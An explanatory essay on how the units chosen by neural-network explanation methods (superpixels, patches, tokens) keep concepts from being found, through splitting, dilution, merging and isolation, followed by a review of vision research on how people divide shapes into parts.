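# How the unit of analysis chosen by an explanation method limits which concepts it can find

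## What explanation methods, concepts and units are

A neural network computes its answers with millions or billions of numerical weights set by an automatic training procedure. You can't learn why the network gave a particular answer by reading those weights. Explanation methods are techniques for working out the reason afterwards. Nearly all of them divide either the input (a photograph, a text) or the activity inside the network into pieces, then report which pieces, or which kinds of piece, the answer depended on. The smallest piece that a method treats as one thing is its *unit of analysis*, or unit.

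An image classifier is a network that assigns each photograph to one category on a fixed list. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) applied an automatic explanation method to such a classifier. The method finds groups of similar image fragments and estimates how much each group matters to a category. For "police van", the most important groups showed tyres and the police logo. Asphalt came out as unimportant, although it appeared in almost every picture. For "basketball", the players' jerseys mattered more than the ball, and the researchers found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training photographs they checked.

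The method also cannot find some concepts at all. It cuts each photograph into connected regions, enlarges each region to the size of a full picture and feeds it to the network alone, so every concept it reports is a kind of region. Suppose the classifier also relied on the logo being above the wheels, or on the distance between the two wheels. No group of regions would correspond to either pattern unless a single region happened to include both objects. The output would still read "tyre, logo", with no sign that anything was missing. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that their discussion covers only concepts that take the form of groups of pixels, and they expect more abstract ones to be difficult to extract automatically.

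### How networks divide their input

A network is made of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those the previous layer produced. In a convolutional network, for years the standard design for images, a layer applies the same set of small detectors at every position in the picture. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes the result as a cube of numbers, with two axes for position in the image and a third for the detectors. An *activation* is the column of numbers at one position in one layer, and it records how strongly each detector responded there. Slicing the cube the other way gives one detector's responses across the whole picture, so even inside the network there is more than one natural way to choose the pieces.

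The vision transformer introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) first cuts a picture into separate *patches*, squares of fixed size. A convolutional network doesn't do this, because its neighbouring windows overlap. An image of H by W pixels yields HW/P² patches of side P, so a picture 512 pixels square gives 1,024 patches of side 16. Each of these patches starts as 768 colour values (16 × 16 pixels, three colours). The network multiplies these values by a learned matrix and adds information about position to produce an activation. The grid doesn't depend on the picture's content, so one patch may hold half a headlight and a strip of bumper.

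Every layer then applies self-attention, an operation that updates each patch's activation with information from all the other patches. Deep in the network, the activation at a patch's position may therefore contain information about much more than the 256 pixels it started from. The network also has one extra position that doesn't correspond to any part of the image, and it computes its final answer from the activation at that position.

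Language models are also transformers, and they divide text into *tokens*. A vocabulary of whole words would never be complete, because new words keep appearing, and splitting text into single characters would make sequences very long. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual compromise, byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Common words stay whole and rarer ones are split, so "highest" may become "high" and "est". *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) reports that a vocabulary typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, of which roughly 30 to 40 per cent are fragments of words. More broadly, a token is any piece of input to a transformer, so a vision transformer's patches are its tokens.

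Barolo gives two examples of how units affect what a network can represent. Until recently, language models could not count the r's in "strawberry" because their input consists of token numbers rather than letters, so the choice of unit limited the network itself. In the second example, the word "bank" enters the first layer as the same list of numbers whether the sentence is about a river or a deposit. By the last layer, the two activations are very different because each has absorbed information from its context. Activations inside a network can therefore represent more than the small units it receives as input.

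### "Where" and "what"

The older family of explanation methods produces *attributions*, which are scores for how much each unit contributed to a prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines the task as splitting one prediction into a contribution for each input feature. An input with d features gets d numbers, and in many methods these should add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the network's output for the input x and its output for a neutral reference x′, such as a blurred copy. For a photograph, the scores usually appear as a heat map.

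A heat map shows which region of an image was important, but not what about that region was important. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a classifier labelled "shovel". The paper's method links the areas marked by the heat map to two recurring patterns, "dirt" and "ski pants". Both are common in training photographs of shovels, which show people in winter clothes clearing a driveway. These patterns suggest why the classifier made the mistake.

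Some experimental evidence supports the distinction. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes a study in which fifty people judged whether a classifier relied on the object in a picture or on a caption printed beneath it. With heat maps, 52 per cent judged correctly, about what guessing would give. With scores for the two candidate concepts, people were almost always right. But the researchers had supplied the two candidates, so the result shows that concept scores help once somebody has thought of the right concepts. *Concept discovery* means trying to find a network's concepts without a human-made list.

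A *concept* in this sense is a recurring pattern that the network represents, which researchers describe as a cluster, a direction or a region among the activations. Yeh and colleagues loosely describe a concept as a vector that stands for a collection of activations, while *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) allows a concept to have several directions. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, uses the word more narrowly, for notions that natural language can describe. The narrower definition helps with safety checks, where somebody has to write the requirement down. But under that definition, a pattern without a name could never count as a concept that a method had missed.

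### The four steps of concept discovery

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, find two steps in every method: extracting the concepts and estimating their importance. Extraction has three parts of its own, and it helps to keep them apart:

1. Divide the inputs into units.
2. Represent each unit by activations.
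3. Group units whose activations are similar, or find directions that many of them share.
4. Score each group's effect on the prediction.

The fourth step can be an intervention. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) blanks out the regions where a concept appears and measures the relative drop in the category's probability. If blanking out the logo lowers the probability of "police van" from 0.8 to 0.2, the logo scores (0.8 − 0.2)/0.8, or 0.75. Other methods leave the picture unchanged, shift the activations slightly in the concept's direction and count how often the category's score rises.

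Most of the mathematical work has gone into the third step. The activations form a table A, with one row per unit. Discovery methods look for a small set of concept vectors V, and a table U of how much of each concept every unit contains, that minimize the error in A ≈ UVᵀ. Plain clustering assigns each unit to exactly one concept. Another technique allows mixtures but forbids negative amounts, and a sparse autoencoder allows only a few concepts per unit out of a very large dictionary. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) concludes that the discovery methods proposed so far "only differ in their constraints".

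The formula is right, but it applies only after someone has decided what a row of A represents. For Ghorbani and colleagues, a row is an irregular region of a photograph. In CRAFT, Fel and colleagues used a rectangular crop instead, partly because the filler around a cut-out region can introduce artefacts. In other methods, a row is one position in a convolutional layer, or one token. Shuffling the rows doesn't change the fitting error, so the procedure makes no use of which units were next to each other. Any such information must already be in the individual activations. Attribution methods have a similar limitation. Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions and organise their survey around five mathematical choices, including the reference input, but all five apply only once the d features are fixed.

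The second step also involves a choice, which interacts with the first. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (2024) passes each region through the network with everything around it set to zero, to exclude context. For vision transformers, Elisha and colleagues instead run the whole image through the network and average the activations of the patches that a region overlaps. Both procedures could return a concept labelled "logo", but VCC's would be based only on the logo's pixels, while the other would also reflect the logo's surroundings, such as the side of a van.

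### Which units researchers choose

One of the usual units is the *superpixel*, a connected group of pixels of similar colour. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes the most common way of making superpixels, an algorithm called SLIC. It treats every pixel as a point with five coordinates, three for colour and two for position, spreads a chosen number of centres evenly over the image, and then clusters the pixels around them. This reduces thousands of pixels to a few hundred regions whose edges tend to follow the edges of objects. SLIC doesn't use the network under study, so two networks that process the same photograph very differently would get identical superpixels.

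| Unit | What it is | What fixes its boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | One point of an image | The image's resolution |
| Superpixel | A connected group of similar neighbouring pixels | Colour and position, compared by an algorithm |
| Patch | A square of fixed size | A regular grid, the same for every image |
| Word | A string of letters | Spaces and punctuation |
| Token (in text) | A word or part of a word | How often characters occur together in a body of text |
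| Sentence or passage | A run of words or tokens | Punctuation, or a length the researcher sets |
| Whole input | The entire image or text | None needed |

Units of the network's activity span the same range of sizes, and no size is best for every purpose. Schwalbe's review includes methods that read a whole layer, methods that average the layer first, and methods that read one position at a time. Reading the whole layer makes it hard to tell where in the image a concept is. Reading single positions solves that problem, but at least one later method uses wider windows again to give the concept model enough context.

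There are early signs that the choice of unit affects which concepts a method finds. *ConceptScope* (2025) says that a method that clusters regions from an automatic segmentation model finds objects, parts and backgrounds but has trouble with textures, colours and subtypes of objects. ConceptScope is a competing method, so this is not a neutral test, but it is what one would expect if the unit influences which concepts are found. The concepts that people label in images are more varied than parts. Schwalbe's list includes heads, legs, materials, colours and attributes of a whole scene such as "rainy", which are hard to assign to any one region of a photograph.

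The choice of unit, made in the first step, may bias discovery towards the parts that people see in objects. Networks may also rely on patterns spread across several units, which the usual methods would miss. Researchers have taken three broad positions on which units to use. The first is to use human-like parts, because people have to understand the result. Elisha and colleagues, for example, build their concepts from regions that match phrases such as "yellow beak". The second is to use the model's own patches and tokens, because the model computes with them. *CFM* (2026), for example, gives each patch its own short list of active concepts. The third is to use larger or differently shaped units. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) averages a language model's activations over passages of 32 to 512 tokens before looking for concepts.

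## How a choice of unit can hide a concept

Suppose a researcher builds two classifiers for police vans. One labels a picture "police van" whenever it contains both a police logo and wheels. The other does so only if the logo is above the wheels. The researcher cuts a photograph of an ordinary police van into regions, with the logo in one and the wheels in another, then greys out the regions in every possible combination and runs both classifiers on each result. The classifiers agree every time, because greying out a region doesn't move anything, and so the logo is still above the wheels whenever both remain. No calculation on these outputs can reveal which classifier depends on the arrangement.

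*Perturbation methods* remove parts of an input and record what happens to the output. Each of the n units is either kept or removed, so there are 2ⁿ possible inputs. We write v(S) for the model's output when only the units in the set S remain. A perturbation method has access to the model only through v, so two models with the same v get the same explanation, even if they would respond very differently to a picture with the logo moved or half of a region repainted.

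A concept can also be lost at a later stage. Most methods condense the 2ⁿ values of v into n scores, one per unit, so models with different v can get equal scores. A richer summary of v can distinguish those models. But if the choice of units gives two models the same v, only a different choice of units or a different kind of test can distinguish them.

### LIME and the Shapley value

One of the best-known perturbation methods is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* to explain one prediction at a time. Its units are words in a text and superpixels in an image. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, set out what the standard software does with a photograph. It makes 1,000 altered copies, in each of which every superpixel has an even chance of staying, and runs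 the model on all of them. It then fits the outputs with a linear formula,

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₙzₙ,

where zᵢ is 1 if unit i stayed in the copy and 0 if it went. Copies with few removals count for more in the fit. The formula is a *surrogate*, a simple stand-in for the model near one particular input, and φᵢ is the score of unit i. Users generally look at the five superpixels with the highest scores.

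This can work well when the concept fits within a single unit. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject but appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, nearly all in the atheism group.

The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Here the units are the players and v is the payoff. Start with every unit removed, put the units back one at a time in random order, and note how much the output changes when unit i arrives. The Shapley value of unit i is the average of that change over all possible orders:

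φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum is over every set S that excludes unit i, and the fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed that LIME and five other methods all use the linear formula above. They also proved that Shapley values are the only scores in this formula that meet three conditions. The scores, together with φ₀, must add up to the model's output. A unit missing from the original input must score zero. If the model changes so that a unit contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score must not fall. Their own method, Kernel SHAP, estimates Shapley values by running LIME's regression with different weights on the copies.

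The theorem determines the scores only after someone has chosen the units. Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) make this point in game-theoretic terms in *MorphoSHAP*: the units are the players, so changing them changes the explanation.

### Splitting

Suppose a picture has two units, A and B, and we construct three models. In the first, the output requires both units. In the second, each unit adds half to the output. In the third, the output requires only one of them.

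| | Both needed | Half for each | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with neither unit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output with A alone | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Output with B alone | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Output with A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values of A and B | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Interaction of A and B | 1 | 0 | −1 |

When the model needs both units, whichever is added last raises the output from 0 to 1. Each unit is last in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. When either unit is enough, the first one added raises the output, and each value is again 0.5. The scores are correct under the Shapley definition, but they don't show that one of these models has a concept made of A and B together.

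LIME also returns 0.5 and 0.5 in all three cases if it weights every copy equally. Its surrogate formula fits the additive model perfectly and accounts for two thirds of the variation in the other two. Ribeiro and colleagues recommend reporting this fit, and a user who did so here would learn that the scores leave something out, but not what is missing.

Each unit's score shrinks as a concept spreads over more units. If a model needs p units at once, each has a Shapley value of 1/p. For a detector of a fixed shape that crosses p superpixels, Garreau and Mardaoui proved that LIME gives each superpixel a score of roughly 1/2ᵖ⁻¹, provided it weights the perturbed copies of the image about equally. With five superpixels, each gets roughly 0.0625, compared with a Shapley value of 0.2. They also note that the score drops from 1 to 0.5 even if only a tiny part of the shape falls into a second superpixel.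 Moving a boundary by a few pixels can therefore halve a region's score with no change in the model.

The bottom row of the table repairs the loss. An *interaction index* measures how far the effect of several units together departs from the sum of their separate effects. For two units it is

v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither).

When the input contains other units, the index averages this difference over the possible combinations of those units being present. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) argue in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* that negation should appear as an interaction between "not" and the word it modifies. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) give the example of a film review with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words mark "never" and "fails" as positive, although the praise depends on the two together.

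Testing groups of units is difficult because there are so many groups. Fifty units make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, and the 1,024 patches of a picture 512 pixels square make 523,776 pairs. According to Kang and colleagues, earlier interaction indices were practical for only about 20 units, while their method, SPEX, can handle about 1,000. SPEX chooses which units to hide in each run by using an error-correcting code, which lets a receiver reconstruct a message from a noisy signal. It then identifies the important groups from the pattern of outputs, without testing every group. This works only if few interactions matter, and the experiments used settings that assumed groups of about five units at most, so SPEX would still miss a concept that needs thirty units at once.

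Within those limits, SPEX can find joint effects that scores for single words miss. Kang and colleagues tested the language model GPT-4o mini on a changed version of the trolley problem, a familiar moral puzzle about diverting a runaway trolley. In the changed version, the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever, yet the model answered wrongly 92.1 per cent of the time. Shapley values attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a joint effect of both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar puzzle instead of the changed one.

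In another of their examples, a model described a photograph as "A dog playing with a basketball", and SPEX found that the patches showing the dog and the ball contributed more together than separately. Kang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model understands the interaction between the two. But a model that needed only a dog and a ball somewhere in the picture would produce the same result, just as both police-van classifiers would have an interaction of 1 between logo and wheels. The index detects joint dependence, and removing patches can't show whether the arrangement matters.

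Pairwise scores can hide three-way interactions, just as single-unit scores can hide pairwise ones. Suppose one constructed model outputs 1 only if three units are all present, while another adds 1/3 to its output for each complete pair. The Shapley-Taylor index, limited to pairs, gives every pair a score of 1/3 in both models. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) also points out that the conditions that single out the Shapley value for individual units do not single out one index for groups. Several indices are available, each with its own extra condition, so a researcher who reports interactions has to choose an index as well as a unit.

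### Dilution

Some concepts are faint in every unit and strong only in the whole. As a constructed example, suppose a slight yellow tint adds 0.2 to some measurement in each of 100 patches, and that everything else in a patch moves the measurement up or down at random with a standard deviation of 1. In a single patch the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.2. Summed over all the patches, the signal is 100 × 0.2 = 20, but the noise is only √100 = 10, because independent variations partly cancel. The ratio is now 2.0. If the noise follows a normal distribution and half of the pictures have the tint, the best cut-off on one patch identifies the tinted pictures correctly 54 per cent of the time. On the sum it does so 84 per cent of the time. (An average would do equally well, since it divides signal and noise by the same number.)

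Large units have the opposite weakness. If a small logo adds 3 to the measurement in one patch and nothing elsewhere, the signal-to-noise ratio in that patch is 3. When the measurements are summed over 100 patches, the ratio falls to 3/10, or 0.3, and the logo is nearly undetectable. In general, summing n units works better than looking at one informative unit only if more than √n of them carry the signal equally, which means more than 10 of 100 patches.

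This calculation somewhat overstates the advantage of large units, because neighbouring patches tend to resemble each other and their noise is not independent. With a correlation of 0.1 between every pair of patches, the ratio for the tint falls from 2.0 to about 0.6. That is still three times the ratio for a single patch, and this gain is part of the reason for averaging activations over long passages before training a sparse autoencoder.

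Attribution methods have a similar problem. Garreau and Mardaoui found that the standard software cut their test photographs into about 60 superpixels on average. If an effect is spread evenly over 60 superpixels, the five that a user normally sees account for about 8 per cent of it, and each contributes no more than any of the other 55.

When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, they gave the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures as "retro", which they said the presence or absence of superpixels cannot explain. How the explanation fails depends on what replaces a removed superpixel. If the replacement is grey, each removal takes away a little sepia, so every superpixel gets a small share of the credit. But by default, according to Garreau and Mardaoui, the software fills a removed superpixel with its own average colour, which is still sepia. A classifier that responded only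 to the average tint would then give the same output for every combination of kept and removed superpixels, and every superpixel would score zero. An evenly blue patch of sky would also score close to zero, however much the model depended on it, because filling it with its average colour leaves it almost the same.

### Merging

A unit that is too large can contain two concepts. Suppose a superpixel on the side of a van always covers both the police logo and a blue stripe, and we construct two classifiers, one that uses only the logo and one that uses only the stripe. Their outputs match when the superpixel is kept and when it is removed. The superpixel's score may be high, but we can't tell from it whether a classifier used the logo or the stripe. Interaction indices don't help, because they also need the two concepts to be in separate units.

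Opposite effects inside a unit can cancel completely. A linear model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that, for such a model, LIME's score for a superpixel is the sum of weight × (pixel value − replacement value) over its pixels. If one half of a superpixel contributes +0.4 and the other half −0.4, the score is zero, the same as for a superpixel that the model ignores.

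Merging also happens in text, though less visibly. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) explain in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* that LIME's unit for text is the distinct word, so if "good" appears ten times in a document, LIME removes all ten occurrences together. In the constructed review "a good cast, but not a good film", the first "good" counts in favour of the film and the second counts against it, but LIME gives the word a single score.

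Smaller units separate concepts that a larger unit merged, but they also split concepts that used to fit inside one unit. An algorithm that divides an image into regions can merge some concepts and split others in the same image. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that superpixels work poorly for LIME when one object partly covers another, when the image is noisy, and on patterns such as zebra stripes, and it proposes letting people draw the regions by hand. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) compared several superpixel algorithms on images of tobacco plants. LIME's default algorithm marked more irrelevant areas than the others. An algorithm that makes small, even regions gave the best results, though it might do worse where the important features are large and uneven.

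Prabhakaran and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison. They kept Kernel SHAP's way of estimating scores but replaced superpixels with connected light or dark shapes, which can nest inside one another. They then restored each picture's pixels in order of their scores and measured how quickly the classifier's confidence returned, on a scale where 1 is best. On satellite photographs, the shapes scored 0.885 and 50 superpixels scored 0.616. On ordinary photographs, the scores were 0.876 and 0.736, and on a set of bird pictures there was no difference. So changing only the units can greatly change an explanation, though not for every kind of picture. The comparison favours units that outline bright or dark objects, and Prabhakaran and colleagues expect their shapes to do less well when a model relies on fine texture.

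### Isolation

Some methods, such as VCC and that of Ghorbani and colleagues, go further than removing a unit and show the network only that unit. The network then has to process a kind of image that was not in its training data, without the information that the surroundings would have provided.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured the damage done by the filler. They blacked out squares of 16 by 16 pixels in photographs and ran ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on them. Its answers shifted towards "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", apparently because it was classifying the pattern of black squares. Once a quarter of the picture was black, its new answers had little to do with the original object. As a result, the regions LIME ranked highest for ResNet-50 changed with the filler colour almost as much as if they had been chosen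 at random, and removing them changed the network's answers about as fast as removing random regions.

A vision transformer doesn't need filler, because a researcher can leave out some of its patches. When Jain and colleagues did this with a small transformer, it mostly kept its original answer or moved to a related one, and its LIME explanations clearly beat random ones. Retraining ResNet-50 on pictures with half of the squares missing also reduced the problem, but the explanations then describe the retrained network instead of the original.

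Neither remedy restores the context. In a hypothetical example, a network that uses the surroundings to distinguish a grey hubcap from a grey dinner plate can't do so when it receives only the disc. The two discs would produce similar activations, so a clustering method would group them together, and the concept "hubcap" would be missing from the results even though the network uses it on whole pictures.

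### Units shown and units read

In this literature, "unit" can mean two things. A unit *shown* is a piece of the input that the model either receives or doesn't. A unit *read* is a position in the network whose activation a researcher records after the model has processed the whole input. An image patch is a unit shown when a researcher removes it from the image, and a unit read when a researcher records the activation at its position in a late layer. The four ways of hiding a concept don't apply equally to both kinds of unit.

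| | Unit shown | Unit read |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Yes | Only while the evidence is still at separate positions |
| Dilution | Yes | Yes, if each position holds a faint share |
| Merging | Yes | Partly, since one activation can hold several concepts |
| Isolation | Yes, most of all when the unit appears alone | No |

Whether a concept is split across positions depends on whether the network has already combined the evidence for it. Self-attention can bring evidence about the logo and the wheels together at one position, and from that layer on a single activation may represent the whole arrangement. Convolutional networks can do something similar on a small scale, such as with high-low frequency detectors, which respond where fine detail borders on a smooth area. If the network combines the evidence only in its last step, or only at the extra position that belongs to no patch, a researcher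 who reads the patches one by one will still miss the arrangement.

Merging is less of a problem when the unit is an activation that the method reads. An activation is a long list of numbers, so the logo and the stripe can lie along different directions in it. A method that looks for directions may separate them if the training pictures also include one without the other, though plain clustering may not. With either method, the activation's position doesn't show where inside the patch each concept was.

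Reading activations after the network has processed the whole picture avoids isolating any region, but it makes a concept's location less certain, because the activation at the logo's position may depend heavily on the rest of the van. This matters for methods that use both kinds of unit, such as ConEx, which finds concepts in activations from the whole picture and scores them by blanking out regions. If a concept found at the logo's position depends mainly on the side of the van, blanking out the logo leaves most of the evidence in place, so the score understates the concept's role in the network.

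## How people divide objects into parts, and how far superpixels follow

Superpixels can make a method more likely to find the parts that people see, but only if their boundaries fall where people would divide the object. Vision scientists have proposed fairly exact rules for where people make these divisions, and have tested several of them. The rules depend on the object's shape, especially the places where its surface or outline curves inward, but SLIC's formula for making superpixels has no term for shape.

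### Why people might use parts at all

In *Parts of recognition*, Hoffman and Richards (1984) proposed that human vision divides a shape into parts before recognising it. The parts and their spatial relations then give a first guess at what the object is, which further processing can correct.

One reason to divide objects into parts is that nobody sees a whole object at once. Its back is out of sight, and other things often hide some of the front. If memory stores shapes by their parts, the visible parts may be enough to recognize the object. Parts also help with objects that bend. A template of an outstretched hand matches a clenched fist poorly, and a separate template for every position of the hand would waste memory. A description by fingers and palm can keep the same parts and change only the relations between them. Hoffman and Richards add that people see parts when they look at shapes,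 even unfamiliar ones.

### The minima rule

Suppose two solid objects of any shape collide at random and stick together. Except in coincidences that have probability zero, their surfaces will meet in a concave crease, one that points into the combined object. Mathematicians call this regularity *transversality*, and a candle in a birthday cake is an everyday example. A concave crease is so a good place to look for the boundary between two parts. Hoffman and Richards don't mean that parts really form this way. The geometry is similar when one part grows out of another, as a nose does from a face, but the crease is smoother.

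The Schröder staircase, an ambiguous line drawing from 1858, provides a simple test of whether people divide objects at concave creases. It looks like an ordinary staircase at first, then suddenly seems to turn upside down. Two dots that lay on the two faces of one step now lie on neighbouring steps. The reversal swaps the solid and empty sides of the surface, so every concave crease becomes convex and every convex crease becomes concave. If people divide the staircase at concave creases, the steps must change in this way.

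Many objects have no sharp creases, so the rule needs a version for smooth shapes. The curvature of an outline at a point is 1/r, where r is the radius of the circle that fits the outline best there. It counts as positive where the outline bulges outward and as negative where it curves into the object. A fingertip that fits a circle of radius 0.8 cm has a curvature of +1.25 per cm, and a cleft between two fingers that fits a circle of radius 0.4 cm has a curvature of −2.5 per cm. Smoothing a concave crease produces a stretch of negative curvature with a lowest value somewhere along it. The *minima rule* for silhouettes puts part boundaries at these lowest points. If κ(s) is the curvature at distance s along the outline, they are the points where

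κ(s) < 0 and κ has a local minimum.

A surface can bend by different amounts in different directions. At each point, it bends most in one direction and least in the direction at right angles to it. The curvatures in these two directions are the principal curvatures, and following either direction from point to point traces a line of curvature. The rule for surfaces puts boundaries wherever a principal curvature reaches a negative minimum along the corresponding line of curvature.

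Hoffman and Richards illustrate this with a drawing of a surface that ripples in rings, with dotted circles in the valleys. People see one ring end and the next begin at roughly the dotted circles. When the page is turned upside down, they see the other side of the surface as solid, and the circles run along the middle of the rings. Only the drawing's orientation has changed, so its colours and edges cannot explain why the parts moved. The well-known picture that looks like either a goblet or two faces works the same way. The minima divide the face into forehead, nose, lips and chin, and the goblet into bowl, stem and base. Hoffman and Richards suspect it is no accident that parts found by the rule are often easy to name.

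The rule can divide the same object in different ways, because the minima depend on the scale. For example, it separates the nose from a face at a coarse scale and a wart from the nose at a finer one.

### Where to cut, and which parts stand out

The minima rule marks points on a silhouette but doesn't join them. A plus sign has four concave corners, and there are several ways to connect them. In *Parsing silhouettes*, Singh, Seyranian and Hoffman proposed the *short-cut rule*, which states that people prefer the shortest cuts, other things being equal. A cut is a straight line between two points of the outline, at least one of which has negative curvature. It must cross an axis of local symmetry, roughly the midline of that stretch of the shape. Without this condition, the shortest line might only shave a sliver off the edge.

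The reason is again transversality. If a thin rod passes through a thick one, the crease runs around the thin rod, so the shorter line across the silhouette matches the real boundary. The rule also handles shapes with too few concave points. A bent elbow has only one, and the cut runs from it to the nearest suitable point on the other side. In five experiments with crosses and elbows, the rule predicted the cuts that people preferred. But Singh and colleagues asked people for cuts, so these results don't show that people divide such shapes unprompted.

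Some parts are more noticeable than others. Hoffman and Singh (1997), in *Salience of visual parts*, proposed that a part's salience depends on three things:

- *Relative size* is the part's area divided by the area of the whole silhouette.
- *Protrusion* is the length of the part's outline, leaving out the cut at its base, divided by the length of that cut.
- *Boundary strength* is greater where the outline turns more sharply at the ends of the cut.

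A finger 7 cm long and 2 cm wide with a semicircular tip has an outline of 6 + 6 + π cm, or about 15.1 cm. Dividing by the 2 cm width of its base gives a protrusion of about 7.6. A semicircular bump on a base of the same width has a protrusion of only about 1.6. Enlarging the whole picture changes neither number.

### Geons

The minima rule can locate a part without a prior description of its shape. Biederman (1987), in *Recognition-by-Components*, instead proposed that vision uses a fixed set of at most 36 simple solids, such as blocks, cylinders, wedges and cones. He called them *geons* and compared them to the roughly 44 speech sounds from which every English word can be built. People can tell geons apart by properties that stay the same when the viewpoint changes, such as whether an edge is straight or curved.

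Both theories have the visual system cut objects at deep concavities, but Biederman's also requires each piece to match a geon, which critics see as its weakness. Singh and Hoffman (2001), in *Part-based representations of visual shape and implications for visual cognition*, object that no geon has a rounded tip, although the difference between a rounded and a pointed tip also survives a change of viewpoint. Geons therefore describe fingers badly. The other theory's rule about boundaries applies to any shape with a reasonably well-behaved surface.

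Biederman stated two limits of his theory that matter for concept discovery. He restricted it to things with definite boundaries, and conjectured that people identify water, sand and snow mainly by texture and colour. He also stressed that the parts alone don't determine what an object is. An arc attached to the side of a cylinder makes a cup, and the same arc attached to the top makes a pail. So even the vision scientists who emphasise parts most assume that people also use information that spans more than one part.

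### What the experiments found

In an early experiment that Singh and Hoffman describe, people saw a half-disc with a wavy edge and chose which of two others looked more like it. One had the same edge, but with the solid and empty sides swapped. The other had a mirror image of the edge with two of its parts swapped. People chose the second one 94 per cent of the time. They should have preferred the identical edge if they were comparing the edges point by point. Their choice makes sense if they compared parts, because swapping the solid and empty sides produces different parts.

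Braunstein, Hoffman and Saidpour (1989) tested the minima rule more directly in three experiments, summarized in *Segmentation of object outlines into parts* (De Winter and Wagemans, 2006). They used eight meaningless rounded shapes, covered in moving dots that made them look solid. In the first experiment, thirteen people saw a shape and then tried to pick out a piece of it from four alternatives. Two of the alternatives came from the shape, one ending at negative minima and the other at the most sharply convex points. In 65 per cent of correct answers, people chose the piece that ended at minima, a significant preference.

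The second experiment offered only one correct piece at a time, and the preference disappeared. Braunstein and colleagues attributed this to participants deliberately swapping the solid and empty sides, which almost half said they had sometimes done. That explanation may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result. In the third experiment, eight people marked the boundaries themselves. The type of boundary again made a difference, and nobody used the points where the outline changes from convex to concave.

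Neither task shows that division into parts happens automatically. Visual search experiments, which Singh and Hoffman also review, come closer to showing this. People look for one odd item in a display, and researchers measure how much the search time increases with the number of items. If it hardly increases, the visual system probably registers the difference early.

In one such experiment, twelve people searched for the odd one out among shapes that each consisted of a bar attached to an oval. Every shape had a gap, either at the concave corners where the bar met the oval or partway along the bar. Both gaps had the same length and direction, and cut off pieces of equal area. If vision already divides the shape at its concave corners, a gap there adds little, while a gap partway along the bar creates an extra division that should stand out. As predicted, when the odd item was present, each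 additional item in the display added only 5.5 milliseconds to the search for a gap partway along the bar, but 19.3 milliseconds to the search for a gap at the corners. Irregular shapes with smooth outlines gave similar figures, 4.8 and 19.5 milliseconds.

In another version of the experiment, the background shapes had no gap. People were on average 86 milliseconds slower when looking for a gap at the concave corners than when looking for one elsewhere, as if a division they already saw was hiding the real one. This is good evidence that people divide simple shapes at concavities without being asked to. However, the shapes had only two parts, and familiar objects are more complicated.

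In a much larger study, De Winter and Wagemans took 88 outlines from line drawings of everyday objects and asked 201 psychology students to draw lines dividing them into important parts. Each student worked on 22 outlines. Half of the outlines were easy to recognise (at least 70 per cent of people in an earlier study had named them correctly) and half were difficult (fewer than 30 per cent had). The researchers discarded about a fifth of the data, mostly because students hadn't followed the instructions, which left 10,773 usable cuts.

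The ends of the cuts clustered at negative minima. De Winter and Wagemans looked at ends within 10 pixels of a notable point on the outline, about 1 per cent of the outline's length, and corrected for how common each kind of point was. After this correction, negative minima accounted for 73 per cent of these ends on the easy outlines and 70 per cent on the difficult ones. About two thirds of complete cuts had at least one end near a negative minimum, but only 22 per cent joined two of them. The minima rule therefore predicts where people will start a cut well, but predicts the whole line much less well.

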